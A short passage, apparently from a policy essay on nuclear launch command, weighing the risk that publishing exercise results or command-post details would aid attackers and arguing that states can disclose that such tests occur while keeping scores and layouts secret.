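Governments can object that any such disclosure may reveal weaknesses. The objection is strongest against publishing exercise results. A record of how often tired officers accept false warnings, and which kinds deceive them, would help anyone who wanted to provoke a launch or hide a real attack among false signals. A list of the people whose consent a launch requires would show an attacker whom to kill or cut off. Inspectors who learned the layout of a command post could pass it to people planning to attack it.

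That is a good reason to keep the scores and layouts secret, but not the existence of the tests. A state could publish how often it holds exercises, confirm that some include false warnings and wrong advice from software, and say whether an outside committee sees the results. Cleared legislators could check the details, as they could with a secret minimum decision time. A rival could not check them, but it would also want the tests to succeed, because it would be the target if they failed.
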